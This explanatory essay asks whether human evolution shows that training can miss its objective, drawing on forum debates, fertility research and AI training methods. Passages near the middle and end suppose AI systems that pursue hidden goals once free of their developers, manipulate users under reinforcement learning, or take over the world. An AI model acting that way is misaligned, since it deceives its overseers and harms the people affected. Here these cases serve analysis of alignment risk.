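TekhneMakre's answer to the problem of distance is to ask people what they are trying to do. In the dialogue, Cannell wanted to count only what has happened so far, and TekhneMakre replied that our "stated and felt intentions" are historical evidence too. If a tenant says she will move out once she has saved enough, her landlord learns something about next year, even if she has never missed a payment.

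On this view, the growth of the human population is weak evidence of what people want. People developed technology for their own reasons, and the power it gave them led to more copies of their DNA. TekhneMakre thinks we learn more from what people do when they don't need one thing to get another. Among the evidence, TekhneMakre cites a personal revulsion at the idea of a humanity made up only of copies of TekhneMakre, and a hope of ending the whole regime in which DNA copies increase.

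In the comments under *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Rob Bensinger adds a test for parents. Richer countries tend to have lower birth rates, so perhaps the way to have the most descendants is to raise many poor children with few options. A parent who wanted only fitness would seriously consider this and find it tempting, and Bensinger says it would be very weird for such a parent to react with revulsion.

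This is good evidence for the weak version, since people know a fair amount about what disgusts them. It could even support the strong version, because if most people intended to abandon DNA and eventually did, every measure that counts only biological offspring would fall to zero, and it would hardly matter which of those measures was right.

The evidence for such a widespread intention is thin, though, and consists mainly of what TekhneMakre feels and imagines that others feel. Tekofsky knows people who make all their major life decisions around the number and quality of their children, but she thinks they are currently a small minority. People can also be wrong about their goals. Alex Flint observes that we can explain our behaviour as the pursuit of almost any X if we want to, and that believing the explanation can make it truer. Flint says that many young adults wrongly believe they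 ultimately value money, and that by the end of their lives they act more and more as if they do.

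## The view that humans are a success by evolution's measure

Jacob Cannell thinks that what people say they want matters much less than how well the species has done. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, the 2023 post that led to the dialogue with TekhneMakre, he argues that human evolution is an example of successful alignment.

Cannell treats natural selection as an optimizer and fitness as its score, where fitness means roughly the number of copies of the genes that define humans. On Cannell's scale, a great ape species picked at random has an expected score of 1, which counts as a mild success, and humans score more than 10,000.

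In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell argues that human brains have been the main force reshaping the world for the last 10,000 years or so, and that they pursue a complicated proxy for fitness that varies from person to person. If the difference between the proxy and fitness had mattered much, their efforts should have lowered the score. The score soared instead, so Cannell concludes that any misalignment had little net effect.

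Cannell accepts that people don't reason about fitness when they eat or have sex, but sees Soares's point about condoms as a complaint about one part of a system that works superbly. A brain that tried to calculate fitness consciously would probably have done worse, since it runs on only 20 watts. Cannell also sees the few people who do try to have as many descendants as possible as a safeguard, because their genes would spread if everyone else's drives failed too often.

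Cannell expects the process that produces advanced AI to align it with human values about as well as evolution aligned humans with fitness, because engineers copy and recombine ideas much as sex recombines genes.

### Humans and the other apes

The figures are easy to check. The World Bank's count, in FRED's *Population, Total for World*, is 8.215 billion people in 2025.

| Species | Estimated number | Humans per ape |
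|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 302,000–673,000 | 12,000–27,000 |
| Sumatran orangutan | 11,694 | 700,000 |
| Eastern gorilla | 6,000–11,000 | 740,000–1.4 million |
| Tapanuli orangutan | 716 | 11.5 million |

The chimpanzee range is the sum of the estimates for the four subspecies in *Apes Overview*. Both orangutan figures are from a 2021–2023 Indonesian survey, reported in Xinhua's *Survey shows Sumatran orangutan population decline amid conservation challenges* (2026). Eastern gorillas include 1,063 mountain gorillas, according to Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026), and between 5,001 and 10,000 Grauer's gorillas, according to the *Abundance Annex* to the *State of the Apes* series. The other great apes are the bonobo, the western gorilla and the Bornean orangutan. The human lead over any of these species would be less than four orders of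 magnitude only if that species had more than 820,000 members, and none is thought to have that many.

So Cannell's number is right, and for most of these species it is an understatement. But the scale is odd, because the human score rises when other apes die, and humans have helped to reduce their numbers. CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, lists habitat loss and poaching among the threats to great apes. If poachers killed half the world's chimpanzees, the human score against chimpanzees would double with no extra human births. Natural disasters can raise the score too. Mongabay's *Orangutan Day* (2026) reports that a cyclone in late 2025 killed an estimated 58 Tapanuli orangutans. Leaving aside a small population that researchers had just discovered, those deaths raised the human score against the species by about 9%.

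Even so, there are a great many people. Hendrycks (2023) also calls humans one of the most successful species on the planet in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a paper that warns about AI. But a large population is weak evidence about a species' motives. A commenter under Cannell's post suggests measuring success by a species' total body mass, which puts cattle ahead of humans, and adds that cattle are ahead only because people breed them for food. Their lead doesn't suggest that cattle are especially good at wanting what selection favoured.

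### Growth that selection does not register

TekhneMakre first replied that Cannell was using the wrong measure of success. Selection promotes genes that become more common relative to their alternatives, and a species can multiply without any gene increasing its share. Suppose 1,000 people have 2,000 copies of some gene between them, and 600 of these are a particular allele.

| | People | Copies of the allele | Copies of its alternative | Allele's share |
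|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 600 | 1,400 | 30% |
| After everyone's family line grows equally | 10,000 | 6,000 | 14,000 | 30% |
| After a collapse that carriers survive better | 100 | 120 | 80 | 60% |

In the second row, Cannell's count has risen tenfold for both alleles, but their shares have not changed. If the same thing happened to every gene, there would have been no selection. In the third row, the allele has lost four fifths of its copies but doubled its share.

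TekhneMakre goes further with two imaginary genes. Gene A helps its carriers reproduce slightly more than other people but makes everyone reproduce slightly less. Suppose that without gene A each person leaves 1.05 offspring on average, counting each child for only one parent. Carriers always leave 0.05 more than non-carriers, but everyone's total falls as the gene spreads, by 0.2 once the whole population has it. The first carriers leave 1.10. When everyone is a carrier, the average is 0.90 and the population shrinks by a tenth each generation. A non-carrier would then leave only 0.85, so selection keeps the gene in place until the population dies out.

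Gene B, by contrast, slightly harms its carriers and benefits everyone. A population in which everybody had gene B could grow quickly, but selection removes the gene before that can happen. If selection maximized population size, gene B would spread.

Cannell answers that species, like genes, are replicators. A gene that is too successful at its neighbours' expense can destroy the group it lives in, which creates pressure for defences, such as those organisms have against viruses and self-copying DNA. Another commenter notes that some species have always left more descendant species than others, as the ancestor of all mammals did.

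That is true, but selection among species has had far fewer chances to act. A species with a million members and a generation time of 25 years goes through 40 billion births in a million years, and differences in who survives and breeds can change allele frequencies in every generation. Over the same period, the survival of the species is a single event. TekhneMakre thinks that nearly all of the selection that shaped humans was within the species. On that view, Cannell has picked out a spectacular result after the fact and called it the goal of the search.

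TekhneMakre concedes that when a species has room to expand, selection comes closer to favouring a larger total, although only until the species fills the available space. Humans seem to fit this exception, because they have kept making more room through farming and industry. But the population in the second row of the table also had room to expand, and its extra people did not change any allele's share.

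A commenter on Cannell's side points out that the relative measure is awkward too, because it would give a perfect score to a gene that became universal while cutting its population from a million to ten. If the last ten then died, the gene's share would be zero divided by zero. Selection can favour a gene that leads to extinction, because later effects don't influence which genes spread now. A measure of selection should reflect that, even though most people would call the outcome an evolutionary failure.

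### Did imperfect drives build industry?

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* explains how imperfect motives could have led to such a large population. People who thought about little except having babies might never have built the industrial civilization that let the population explode. On this account, it is doubtful that humans with a stronger urge to reproduce would be more numerous today.

A commenter asked how anyone could define that claim, let alone measure it. The post's author agreed it was the most speculative part of the argument but still thought it worth considering. Humans could have evolved a stronger sex drive or an obsession with babies but didn't, which suggests such drives had drawbacks. People with other interests look after their communities and think about their surroundings, and both can help children survive.

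The drawback is plausible, since longer gaps between births can mean more surviving children. But industry arrived far too late to explain why Stone Age selection left human drives as they are. Selection depended only on what a drive did for its carriers and their relatives at the time. If a love of tinkering had left tinkerers with fewer children and benefited everybody equally, it would have been like gene B, and selection would have worked against it. More likely it helped the tinkerers themselves, and the later growth in population was a side effect.

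The post also addresses the objection to calling a whole species fit, arguing that anyone who asks whether "humans" are aligned with evolution has already agreed to talk about the species as a whole. This argument works against people who use "humans" loosely, but not against TekhneMakre, who distinguishes individual humans from humanity and says that neither is trying to increase the number of DNA copies.

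### Side effects of power

TekhneMakre thinks human population growth was a side effect, and that the power people gained from technology produced more of them only for a while. If so, the growth may be weak evidence of how closely human aims match fitness. More food and better tools help with almost any goal, so an agent with quite different aims would have looked successful too. Suppose an AI wants computers and earns its developer a fortune for ten years because money buys computers. The developer's profits would be a poor guide to what the AI will do once it can get computers without the developer.

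Cannell objects to the words "for a while" because they imply that the numbers will collapse. The numbers have grown so far, and whether they will collapse is part of what the two disagree about.

An argument that AI will wipe out humanity would be circular if it used that outcome as evidence that evolution failed to align humans. But forecasts of a smaller population need not mention AI. Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024) reports that the United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the peak at 10.6 billion in 2092. These forecasts are based on data on births and deaths, so they aren't circular. They also support Cannell's view, because 10.2 billion people would still outnumber today's chimpanzees by more than 10,000 to one.

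A better reply to the charge of circularity came from a commenter who imagined an AI whose developers can read its internal states. If they saw it planning to kill them, they would have strong evidence of misalignment before it acted. Cannell agreed that observing such a state would count as evidence, unlike predicting the murder. But then TekhneMakre's evidence from people's stated intentions, including the hope of abandoning DNA, should count too. Cannell answers that the information in DNA might survive inside computers, perhaps in far more copies than now. Humans could then still score highly, if the score counts copies of the information rather than the molecules.

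### How low a score counts as failure

People also have far fewer children than they could, as the figures for sperm donors show. One commenter guessed that even if humans succeed in aligning advanced AI with their own wishes, the future will reach about 1% of what it could by evolution's measure. Cannell didn't dispute the guess but denied that 1% is a failure. Cannell argued that we don't say the richest people have failed to become rich, though they had about $100 billion at the time, or 0.1% of the $100 trillion that might be the greatest possible fortune. Cannell added that the usual warning is that AI will kill everyone, not that it will hold humanity below 1% of the best possible future.

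This is a fair objection to comparing outcomes with a maximum, since almost anything looks like a failure beside the best conceivable result. But Cannell's own threshold for success is too low. Cannell counts only extinction or something close to it as failure, and would call it a partial success for evolution if a few million humans survived in living bodies or in detailed simulations. By the same standard, an AI that killed 99.9% of humanity, leaving about eight million people, would be a partial success for its developers.

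Cannell also points out that we have found no ruins left by extinct intelligent species. If intelligence usually made species stop reproducing, we might expect to find traces of clever dinosaurs, or of cities built by ancient relatives of the elephant. But Cannell suspects that we find none partly because intelligence is rare, and in that case there would be no ruins whether or not it is dangerous. We know of only one species, our own, that has developed this kind of intelligence. Its survival would be no great surprise even if half of all intelligent species destroyed themselves, especially since only a surviving species can ask the question.

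### Whose success

Cannell's most general reply is that critics should judge alignment by the population, not by individuals. Selection needs some individuals to fail, so one person's childlessness isn't evidence of whether evolution aligned humanity. Cannell even thinks a population can be perfectly aligned when almost none of its members are, because individual errors cancel out.

Errors cancel when they point in different directions, which is why the average of a thousand guesses at an ox's weight is often close. But averaging doesn't help if everyone relies on a scale that reads 50 kilograms too high. Those who stress contraception are describing this kind of shared error, since millions of people are making the same choice to have fewer children than they could raise.

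The species-wide count might be a sixth candidate for what selection maximizes, but it resembles some of the existing ones. A growing population has a high average absolute fitness, and MAX-B is the claim that selection reliably pushes that average up. Gene A is another counterexample to that claim. Cannell's definition of failure is close to Thoday's measure, but that measure doesn't include population size, so it doesn't support the figure of four orders of magnitude. Biologists who study selection among species usually compare how often species split and how often they die out. *Homo sapiens* has no daughter species so far, so it scores zero on the first.

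The size of the world's population is better understood as the answer to a separate question from the one Grafen and Nowak dispute, and neither would try to settle their dispute by counting people. LessWrong's *Evolution*, a reference page on the forum that hosted much of this debate, gives relative reproductive fitness as evolution's single clear criterion. That is too simple, given the biologists' dispute, but Cannell's disagreement with it is mostly about whose success to count. A person who has one child when similar people raise three has usually done badly by all five measures, even though the species numbers eight billion.

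Cannell can therefore accept the weak version of the analogy, and more or less does, calling it true but uninteresting that individual humans don't optimize for inclusive fitness. Cannell disputes the strong version, where much depends on whether future AI will resemble a species or an individual. Cannell's optimism assumes that many AI systems will develop alongside one another, as people did. If the first very capable AI suddenly took over the world, Cannell says, it would be more like a single medieval person who had gained magical powers. Cannell gives a 50% to 90% chance that such a person would leave a world that still scored reasonably well on inclusive fitness, and says that such odds for AI would still mean a high risk of disaster.

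## Whether low modern fertility reduces genetic success

Cannell judges human success by the number of people alive, and Cannell's opponents point to the children that people choose not to have. Neither fact shows whether people with small families end up with fewer descendants. If their children and grandchildren made up the difference, contraception would be a poor example of people departing from what selection favoured. Researchers can test this with records that cover several generations.

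### Birth rates

Demographers usually report the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have over her life if she gave birth at each age at this year's rate for women of that age. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the world figure at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. In 1950 it was almost 5, according to bne IntelliNews' *Which countries have fertility rates above the replacement level*.

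Where few children die, a population replaces itself at about 2.1 children per woman. The figure is above two because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children. Where more children die, the replacement rate is higher. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded in August 2026 that the world had probably fallen below replacement that year for the first time. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that they expect the world's population to peak in 2056, about three decades earlier than the UN projects.

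MUFG's *Startling Math of TFR* (2026) gives UN estimates of the total fertility rate, in children per woman, for the 20 largest economies. Only Saudi Arabia, at 2.27, is above the replacement level of 2.1. Indonesia is at 2.08 and India at 1.93. The median is 1.5, and South Korea is lowest at 0.76. BioEdge (2026) summarizes a forecast in *The Lancet* that 76% of countries and territories will be below replacement by 2050 and more than 97% by 2100.

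These fertility rates only roughly measure how many children people end up having. If women who would have given birth at 27 wait until 32, the rate drops for several years, even if they all eventually have two children. Low averages also don't show which alleles are becoming more common, so a useful test has to compare people with larger and smaller families in the same population.

### Number against investment

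The idea that fewer births can mean more descendants comes from the study of birds. The ornithologist David Lack argued that birds lay the number of eggs that gives them the most young they can feed (recounted in Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2016, *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*). Suppose each chick in a brood of n has a survival chance of 1 − 0.1n. The expected number of survivors is then n × (1 − 0.1n), which is 2.1 for three chicks, 2.5 for five and 2.1 for seven. Selection would favour laying five eggs, even in a bird that could lay seven.

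Biologists have tested this by moving hatchlings from one nest to another. If Lack was right, the nests they left alone should produce the most survivors. In some experiments they did, but in others the enlarged broods produced more. Kestrels with enlarged broods raised more young that season but were less likely to survive to breed again, so they raised fewer young over their lifetimes.

For humans, the number of grandchildren is a product of three things:

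grandchildren = births × chance of surviving to adulthood × average number of children per survivor

Having fewer births increases genetic success only if it raises the other two terms by enough. In a rich country the survival term can barely rise. If 99 children in 100 already reach adulthood, perfect care could add only about 1%, so almost all of the gain would have to come from the last term. The economist Jason Collins argues in *Socioeconomic status versus fitness* that the extra investment must at some stage lead to more children, or it will have raised status but not fitness.

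### Birth spacing among the !Kung

The most famous human application of Lack's argument concerns the !Kung, hunter-gatherers of northwestern Botswana. Older !Kung women reported an average of 4.7 births, which is low for people without contraceptives. This is partly because frequent breastfeeding suppresses ovulation. Konner (2016) recorded !Kung mothers nursing about four times an hour, and they usually weaned a child at three or four, during the next pregnancy.

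Mothers also carried their infants for most of the day. *Inter-birth intervals* (Blurton Jones, 2016) opens with a !Kung saying that a woman who gives birth to one child after another has "a permanent backache". In 1986 Nicholas Blurton Jones found that !Kung children born after short gaps between births were much more likely to die. The gaps women actually left, typically about four years, seemed to give them the most surviving children.

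*Foraging Returns of !Kung Adults and Children* (Blurton Jones, Hawkes and Draper, 1994) attributed the !Kung's low birth rate to the work of feeding children who cannot feed themselves. In one set of observations, !Kung children foraged on only 4 of 244 child-days. Food is far from the dry-season water holes, and parents feared that children would get lost in the flat, featureless country. The researchers measured how much food people could collect at different distances from camp, and calculated that a child was most useful at home, cracking nuts. The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania, have better landmarks and live closer to food. Hadza children aged five to ten brought home around 700 kilocalories a day in the seasons studied, and Hadza women averaged 6.2 births.

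This fits Lack's reasoning well, but the result on birth spacing has not held up elsewhere. In *Some current ideas about the evolution of the human life history*, Blurton Jones, Hawkes and O'Connell report Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado's findings on the Ache, foragers in Paraguay. Short gaps between births did raise child deaths, but so slightly that Ache mothers would have had more surviving children if they had spaced births much more closely. Help from relatives may hide some of the harm, because a grandmother is likely to help the daughter who has had too many children too quickly. Infertility may also help explain the !Kung figures. Sexually transmitted infections became much more common when herders arrived in the 1950s and may have left some women infertile, which would lower the birth rate without being a reproductive strategy.

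Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder reviewed the later studies. Among hunter-gatherers, including the !Kung, researchers did not find that children were less likely to survive if their mothers had more births over a lifetime. Among farmers they did, but only one study showed a point beyond which extra births reduced the total number of surviving children. The reviewers think the trade-off between number of births and child survival shaped the human body, for example by making single births the norm, but explains little of why women in the same community have different numbers of children.

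### Family limits before contraception

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala argues that people limited their families long before contraception, citing evidence mostly from an anthropology book. The Ache killed or abandoned about a fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children per family. During one period of fieldwork among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Practices varied widely, though, and !Kung parents resorted to infanticide in only about 1% of births.

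Sotala also cites the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning people to the habits of foragers, after thousands of years in which farming favoured large families. On this view, modern parents decide how many children to have using the same evolved sense that foragers used, in similar conditions.

The numbers don't fit this very well. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis*, using figures compiled from earlier fieldwork, reports that women in five hunter-gatherer populations averaged 6.2 births, about three years apart. Blurton Jones (2024) reports in *Controversies and Unfinished Business in Hadza Demography and Evolutionary Ecology* that the Hadza population was growing by 1.4% to 1.6% a year in the second half of the 20th century. At that rate, a population doubles every 43 to 50 years. If a generation lasts 28 years, each Hadza woman was replaced by about 1.5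 women in the next generation. At South Korea's current birth rate, each woman is replaced by fewer than 0.4.

Infanticide doesn't always lower fitness, either. A !Kung or Ache mother nursing a two-year-old might lose both children if she tried to feed a newborn as well, and parents often said they killed newborns so that their existing children would survive. Sotala is right that limiting families is ancient, but it could increase fitness where food was scarce and there was no medical care. The comparison shows that modern low fertility is compatible with genetic success only if limiting families also increases fitness in a place like Seoul.

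### Whether small families pay off later

Hillard Kaplan and colleagues interviewed 7,107 men in Albuquerque between 1990 and 1993 for their 1995 paper *Does observed fertility maximize fitness among New Mexican men?* If small families were the best strategy in a modern economy, men who had few children should have had the most grandchildren, but they did not. Children from larger families got less education and earned less, but their fathers did not have fewer grandchildren as a result.

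The sample included only men, who may not know about every child they have fathered. It also reached no further than grandchildren, and perhaps the advantage of a good education takes longer to show up in family size.

In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) began with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They used official registers to trace nearly all of these people, and all their registered descendants, up to 2009. The original cohort averaged 1.7 children each, and those children averaged 1.8.

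Small families did bring worldly success. People whose parents had one or two children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher, and incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher, than people whose parents had seven or more. The benefit was largest in families that were already well off. It faded over the generations but was still detectable in the original parents' great-grandchildren. The number of children the original parents had explained 2.0% of the variation in education among their children, 1.1% among their grandchildren and 0.3% among their great-grandchildren.

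None of this success produced extra descendants. Lower fertility did not improve the survival, marriage rates or fertility of later generations. The cohort members' number of great-grandchildren rose in an essentially straight line with their number of children, without peaking at a moderate family size or levelling off among the largest families. Since childless people have no great-grandchildren, someone with four children therefore had roughly twice as many great-grandchildren as someone with two.

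Goodman and colleagues also estimated each person's long-term fitness, because the youngest generations were still having children in 2009. For each cohort member, they multiplied every living descendant's expected number of future children by the descendant's relatedness to that member, then added up the results. Suppose a woman has one child who is past childbearing, two grandchildren who can each expect one more child, and three great-grandchildren who can each expect 1.9. Her score is (½ × 0) + (¼ × 2) + (⅛ × 5.7) = 1.21. The number of children a person had (lifetime reproductive success) correlated with this score at 0.84, and the number of grandchildren at 0.97. Lifetime reproductive success is therefore quite a good stand-in for longer-term measures in a modern population.

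The study can't rule out that people with many children have other advantages, such as better health or happier marriages, that hide any drawback of large families. Biologists can test for this in birds by moving hatchlings between nests, but nobody randomly assigns family sizes to couples. The researchers found the same linear relationship in richer and poorer families, so wealth probably isn't hiding a drawback, but health or temperament could be. They also counted only direct descendants, which leaves out any genetic success a childless aunt gains by paying for her nephews' education.

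Some studies of other populations seem to suggest that having fewer children does not reduce genetic success. Pehlivanoglu (2022) cites Robert Lynch's study of Icelandic family trees, which found that people with more siblings lived shorter lives and had fewer children. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, found a trade-off between the number and quality of children in pre-industrial families. But small families are the better strategy only if each extra child reduces the siblings' fertility by enough to outweigh the addition of that child. If each extra sibling cut a child's own fertility by 5%, a couple with three children would still have 3 × 0.95 = 2.85 units of later fertility, compared with 2 for a couple with two. Gillespie and colleagues accept that women in modern societies no longer have the number of children that would maximize their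 fitness.

On the evidence so far, a couple who stop at one child when they could raise three end up with fewer descendants, and greater wealth in later generations doesn't make up the difference.

### Which alleles are gaining

Losing descendants is not quite the same as losing gene copies relative to other people, and geneticists can now study this directly using polygenic scores. To calculate a person's score for a trait such as years of schooling, they weight each of thousands of genetic variants by how strongly it is associated with the trait, then add up the weights of the variants the person carries.

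*Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, a 2017 paper by Augustine Kong and colleagues, found that Icelanders with higher genetic scores for education had children later and had fewer of them. The effect was stronger in women. It remained among people with the same amount of schooling, so time spent at university cannot fully explain it. Among 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade.

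That change is tiny over one lifetime. If a generation lasts 28 years, the average falls by 0.028 standard deviations per generation. By the Price equation, and ignoring differences in timing, we would expect that change if each extra standard deviation in the score went with about 3% fewer children. Over a thousand years at the same pace, the average would fall by a whole standard deviation, though there is no reason to expect the pace to stay the same for that long. Kong and colleagues also point out that their score captures only part of the genetic influence on education, so the full change could be two or three times as fast.

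Later studies used larger samples. *Human capital mediates natural selection in contemporary humans*, a 2022 paper by David Hugh-Jones and Abdel Abdellaoui, compared 33 polygenic scores with family size in about 410,000 British people. Scores that predict better health, more education and higher earnings were mostly associated with having fewer children, especially among poorer people and younger parents. The association reversed among people who became parents late. In 2023, Iain Mathieson and colleagues searched the genomes of up to 785,604 people of European ancestry for variants linked to having more children or to having none. They found 43 regions, many involved in puberty, sex hormones or the age at first birth.

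A trait and the genetic variants associated with it can have opposite relationships with fertility. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compares brothers who took the same tests for military service. Men in the lowest scoring category had 0.58 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, and those in the highest had 0.14 more. In Iceland, the variants linked with schooling were associated with having fewer children. These results don't contradict each other, because the Swedish study measured men's test scores and the Icelandic one measured DNA in both sexes, but they call for caution about which kind of person selection now favours.

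For the evolution analogy, whether allele shares are changing matters more than the direction of the change. Some alleles are losing share because their carriers have fewer children, so critics of the contraception example can't say that everyone has reduced their fertility equally and nobody has lost genetic share. But these shifts are much too small and slow to have caused the fall in world fertility, which has more than halved since 1950, in about three generations.

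### Whether high fertility will return

If people who want large families pass on that tendency, they should make up more of each generation, and birth rates should eventually rise. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (Jason Collins and Lionel Page, 2019) adds this effect to a population forecast. UN forecasters assume that fertility in rich countries settles around a long-run average. Collins and Page let that average evolve, and their model forecasts rising fertility and a larger world population than the UN expected.

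A simplified version shows how fast this could happen. Suppose couples have 1.5 children on average, with a variance of 1.5. Large families contribute more children, so the average child's parents had 1.5 + (1.5 / 1.5) = 2.5 children, one more than the average couple. Suppose also that heritability, the proportion of the differences between people that is due to genes, is 20%. The next generation's average then rises by a fifth of that one-child difference, to 1.7. If the variance stays equal to the average, fertility returns to 2.1 in three generations.

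The weak point is the assumption that everything else stays constant. If housing costs or new habits lower the average number of children by 0.3 each generation, births keep falling despite selection. Which alleles raise fertility may also change. Before reliable contraception, a strong sex drive could lead to a large family, but now a large family may require a strong desire for children.

Samuel Arenberg and colleagues raised a more basic objection in a 2022 research note, arguing that the transmission of high fertility from parents to children is not enough for long-run population growth. Suppose couples in a religious community average three children, or 1.5 per parent. If only 60% of the children stay in the community and keep its habits, each parent is replaced by 0.9 members and the community shrinks. It can keep shrinking indefinitely even if its birth rate stays well above everyone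 else's.

Family size can pass only weakly from parents to children. In the Swedish cohort, after Goodman and colleagues adjusted for social class and circumstances at birth, people whose parents had seven or more children had only 0.05 standard deviations more children than people whose parents had one or two. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, although it would have been somewhat larger if children from large families had not died more often. Genes could still matter in later generations, who had better contraception and so more control over how many children they had. But a forecast that fertility will rebound quickly requires a stronger correlation between parents' and children's family sizes than this cohort showed.

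A rebound in fertility would support Cannell, who relies on people with an unusually strong wish for descendants as a safeguard for the species. But it would take generations, and it would happen because other people replaced today's typical people, not because today's people changed what they want.

### Why births fell

Modern contraceptives cannot be the main cause, because the decline began long before them. *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) dates the decline to the start of the 19th century in France and to between 1880 and 1920 in most of Europe and North America. American fertility fell until the mid-1930s, rose to a peak in the late 1950s and was below replacement by the mid-1970s. This timing fits poorly with Yudkowsky's picture, in which alignment held until a burst of technology broke it, if that technology is supposed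 to be the pill. Schools, wages and clean water would be better candidates.

Kaplan and colleagues explain the fall in fertility as a mismatch between human psychology and modern economies. Foragers' wealth was almost all food, and a well-fed woman conceives more easily, so foragers who were good at getting resources automatically had more children. Money and land don't affect ovulation in the same way. People still try to gain wealth and skill for themselves and their children, but the extra wealth no longer makes them more fertile.

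Cost also helps explain low fertility. As death rates fell and employers paid more for education, each child became more expensive to raise to the standard that parents wanted. Women's wages rose, so time spent at home meant more lost income. But cost cannot be the whole explanation. People in rich countries could afford to raise more children than foragers do, and the Swedish families that spent more on each child did not end up with more descendants. Parents stop at two because they think each child should have far more than it needs to grow up and have children.

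Culture helps set that standard. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder suggest that people copy the families of the most prestigious members of their community, who tend to invest heavily in a few children. Relatives may also encourage births more than friends and colleagues do, so the family size people consider normal could fall as they move away from their kin. Researchers have not worked out how much of the decline is due to each cause, and they may not be able to, because the causes affect one another. For example, a rise in the return to education lowers births only among people who care about their children's careers.

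The records show much less about parents' motives than about their behaviour. Parents who cared more about their children's prospects than about the number of their descendants would have acted as the Swedish parents did, but so would parents who wanted as many descendants as possible and wrongly believed that a good education was the way to get them. Some low fertility is also unintended. Kaplan and colleagues argue that many educated people want two children and end up with one or none, because they spend years training and looking for the right partner, and then find it harder to conceive. But even two children would have left them well short of what the Swedish records suggest was possible.

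## Whether a written training objective makes AI a different case

AI training has a defined objective, even if evolution had none. A program calculates the value of that objective at every training step, whereas researchers had to trace thousands of Swedish families to learn whether small families leave fewer descendants.

People draw opposite conclusions from the fact that AI has a written training objective. If human motives departed from fitness because selection never favoured one thing consistently, then a consistent objective should work better, and the human case gives little reason to worry about AI. But if motives can depart even from an exact objective, AI could end up misaligned however biologists define fitness.

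### A constant, chosen and dense signal

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala argues that engineers who train a model to classify pictures reward the same thing throughout, whereas the traits that natural selection favours keep changing. An AI trained only to care about human well-being would also lack the competing desires that humans have. Sotala therefore thinks its good behaviour might carry over to new conditions better than ours did, but calls this weak evidence and advises caution about analogies in general.

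Developers also choose what to reward. A 2026 blog post argues that training is therefore more like selective breeding than natural selection. Breeders decide which animals reproduce and what surroundings they live in, much as developers decide which texts and tasks a model learns from. People bred dogs to live and work with humans rather than for general fitness, and many breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano similarly thinks that if humans had been bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, they would probably have both traits across the present range of human behaviour, and that the method might fail only far beyond that range.

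The post describes a scenario in which superintelligent dogs replace people with ideal owners, who love the dogs and play with them more than any human could. It doesn't claim that dogs would be safe no matter how intelligent they were.

Breeding can also go wrong with ordinary animals. In *The Standard Analogy*, Doomimir mentions insects that researchers selected for small populations. The insects ate one another's larvae instead of breeding less. A MIRI employee, asked about the breeding comparison, gave the example of a tiger's coat. A tiger's prey can't easily tell orange from green, so selection for tigers that prey don't notice produced an animal that looks bright orange to humans. The employee expects training to control what developers test and leave everything else about a model free to vary.

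Simplicia answers that developers can test far more than a breeder can. Each human life gave selection roughly one number, the count of surviving children. A language model learning to predict text gets a correction for every word or piece of a word, so a single page supplies hundreds. Simplicia adds that neural networks tend to learn the simplest function that fits their data. A model trained on web text should therefore learn to predict web text, not scheme to make the world's text easier to predict.

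Doomimir objects that developers then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Simplicia thinks this is less dangerous than it sounds, because developers often penalize the model for moving far from its original behaviour. In the usual form, training maximizes:

average reward − β × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original model's, and β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a manipulative answer earns one point more than an honest one and β is 0.1. At the maximum, the odds of a manipulative answer are e^(1/0.1), or about 22,000, times the original odds. The trained model then manipulates people about 2% of the time if the original did so one time in a million, and more than 99% of the time if the original did so one time in 100. The penalty therefore does a great deal to prevent behaviour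 that was almost absent from the original model, but very little if the behaviour was merely uncommon.

The training signal is also becoming less dense. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a Chinese language model, says the developers trained the previous version's agents partly by "outcome supervision", which means scoring how a task turned out. They trained GLM-5 on long tasks with many steps. If an agent takes 500 actions and receives one score at the end, the signal is more like a count of surviving children than a correction for every word.

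### MacAskill's criticism and Gillen's reply

In a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosopher William MacAskill thought the analogy was a fine way to explain that a system may not do what its developers trained it to do once conditions change, but a bad guide to how difficult alignment is.

His main reason was that evolution wasn't trying to produce creatures that would maximize fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas developers will be trying to do the equivalent. They can watch a model in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to expose misbehavior. They can shape one mind in detail instead of choosing among random variants, and they can partly read its internal workings. They can also train against a desire to multiply or gain power, which evolution favored.

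Jeremy Gillen replied that MacAskill had misunderstood the purpose of the analogy. On Gillen's reading, the book uses evolution to show only that the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood, even within a single training run. The book's conclusion depends on further premises, including that some of the complications are hard to notice or fix, and that some appear only after an AI has thought for a long time, corrected itself or built other AIs. Gillen thinks MacAskill's list bears on those premises, not on the analogy, because it is about noticing and fixing problems. Gillen adds that the odd behaviour of existing models shows that current methods of noticing and fixing problems don't work well.

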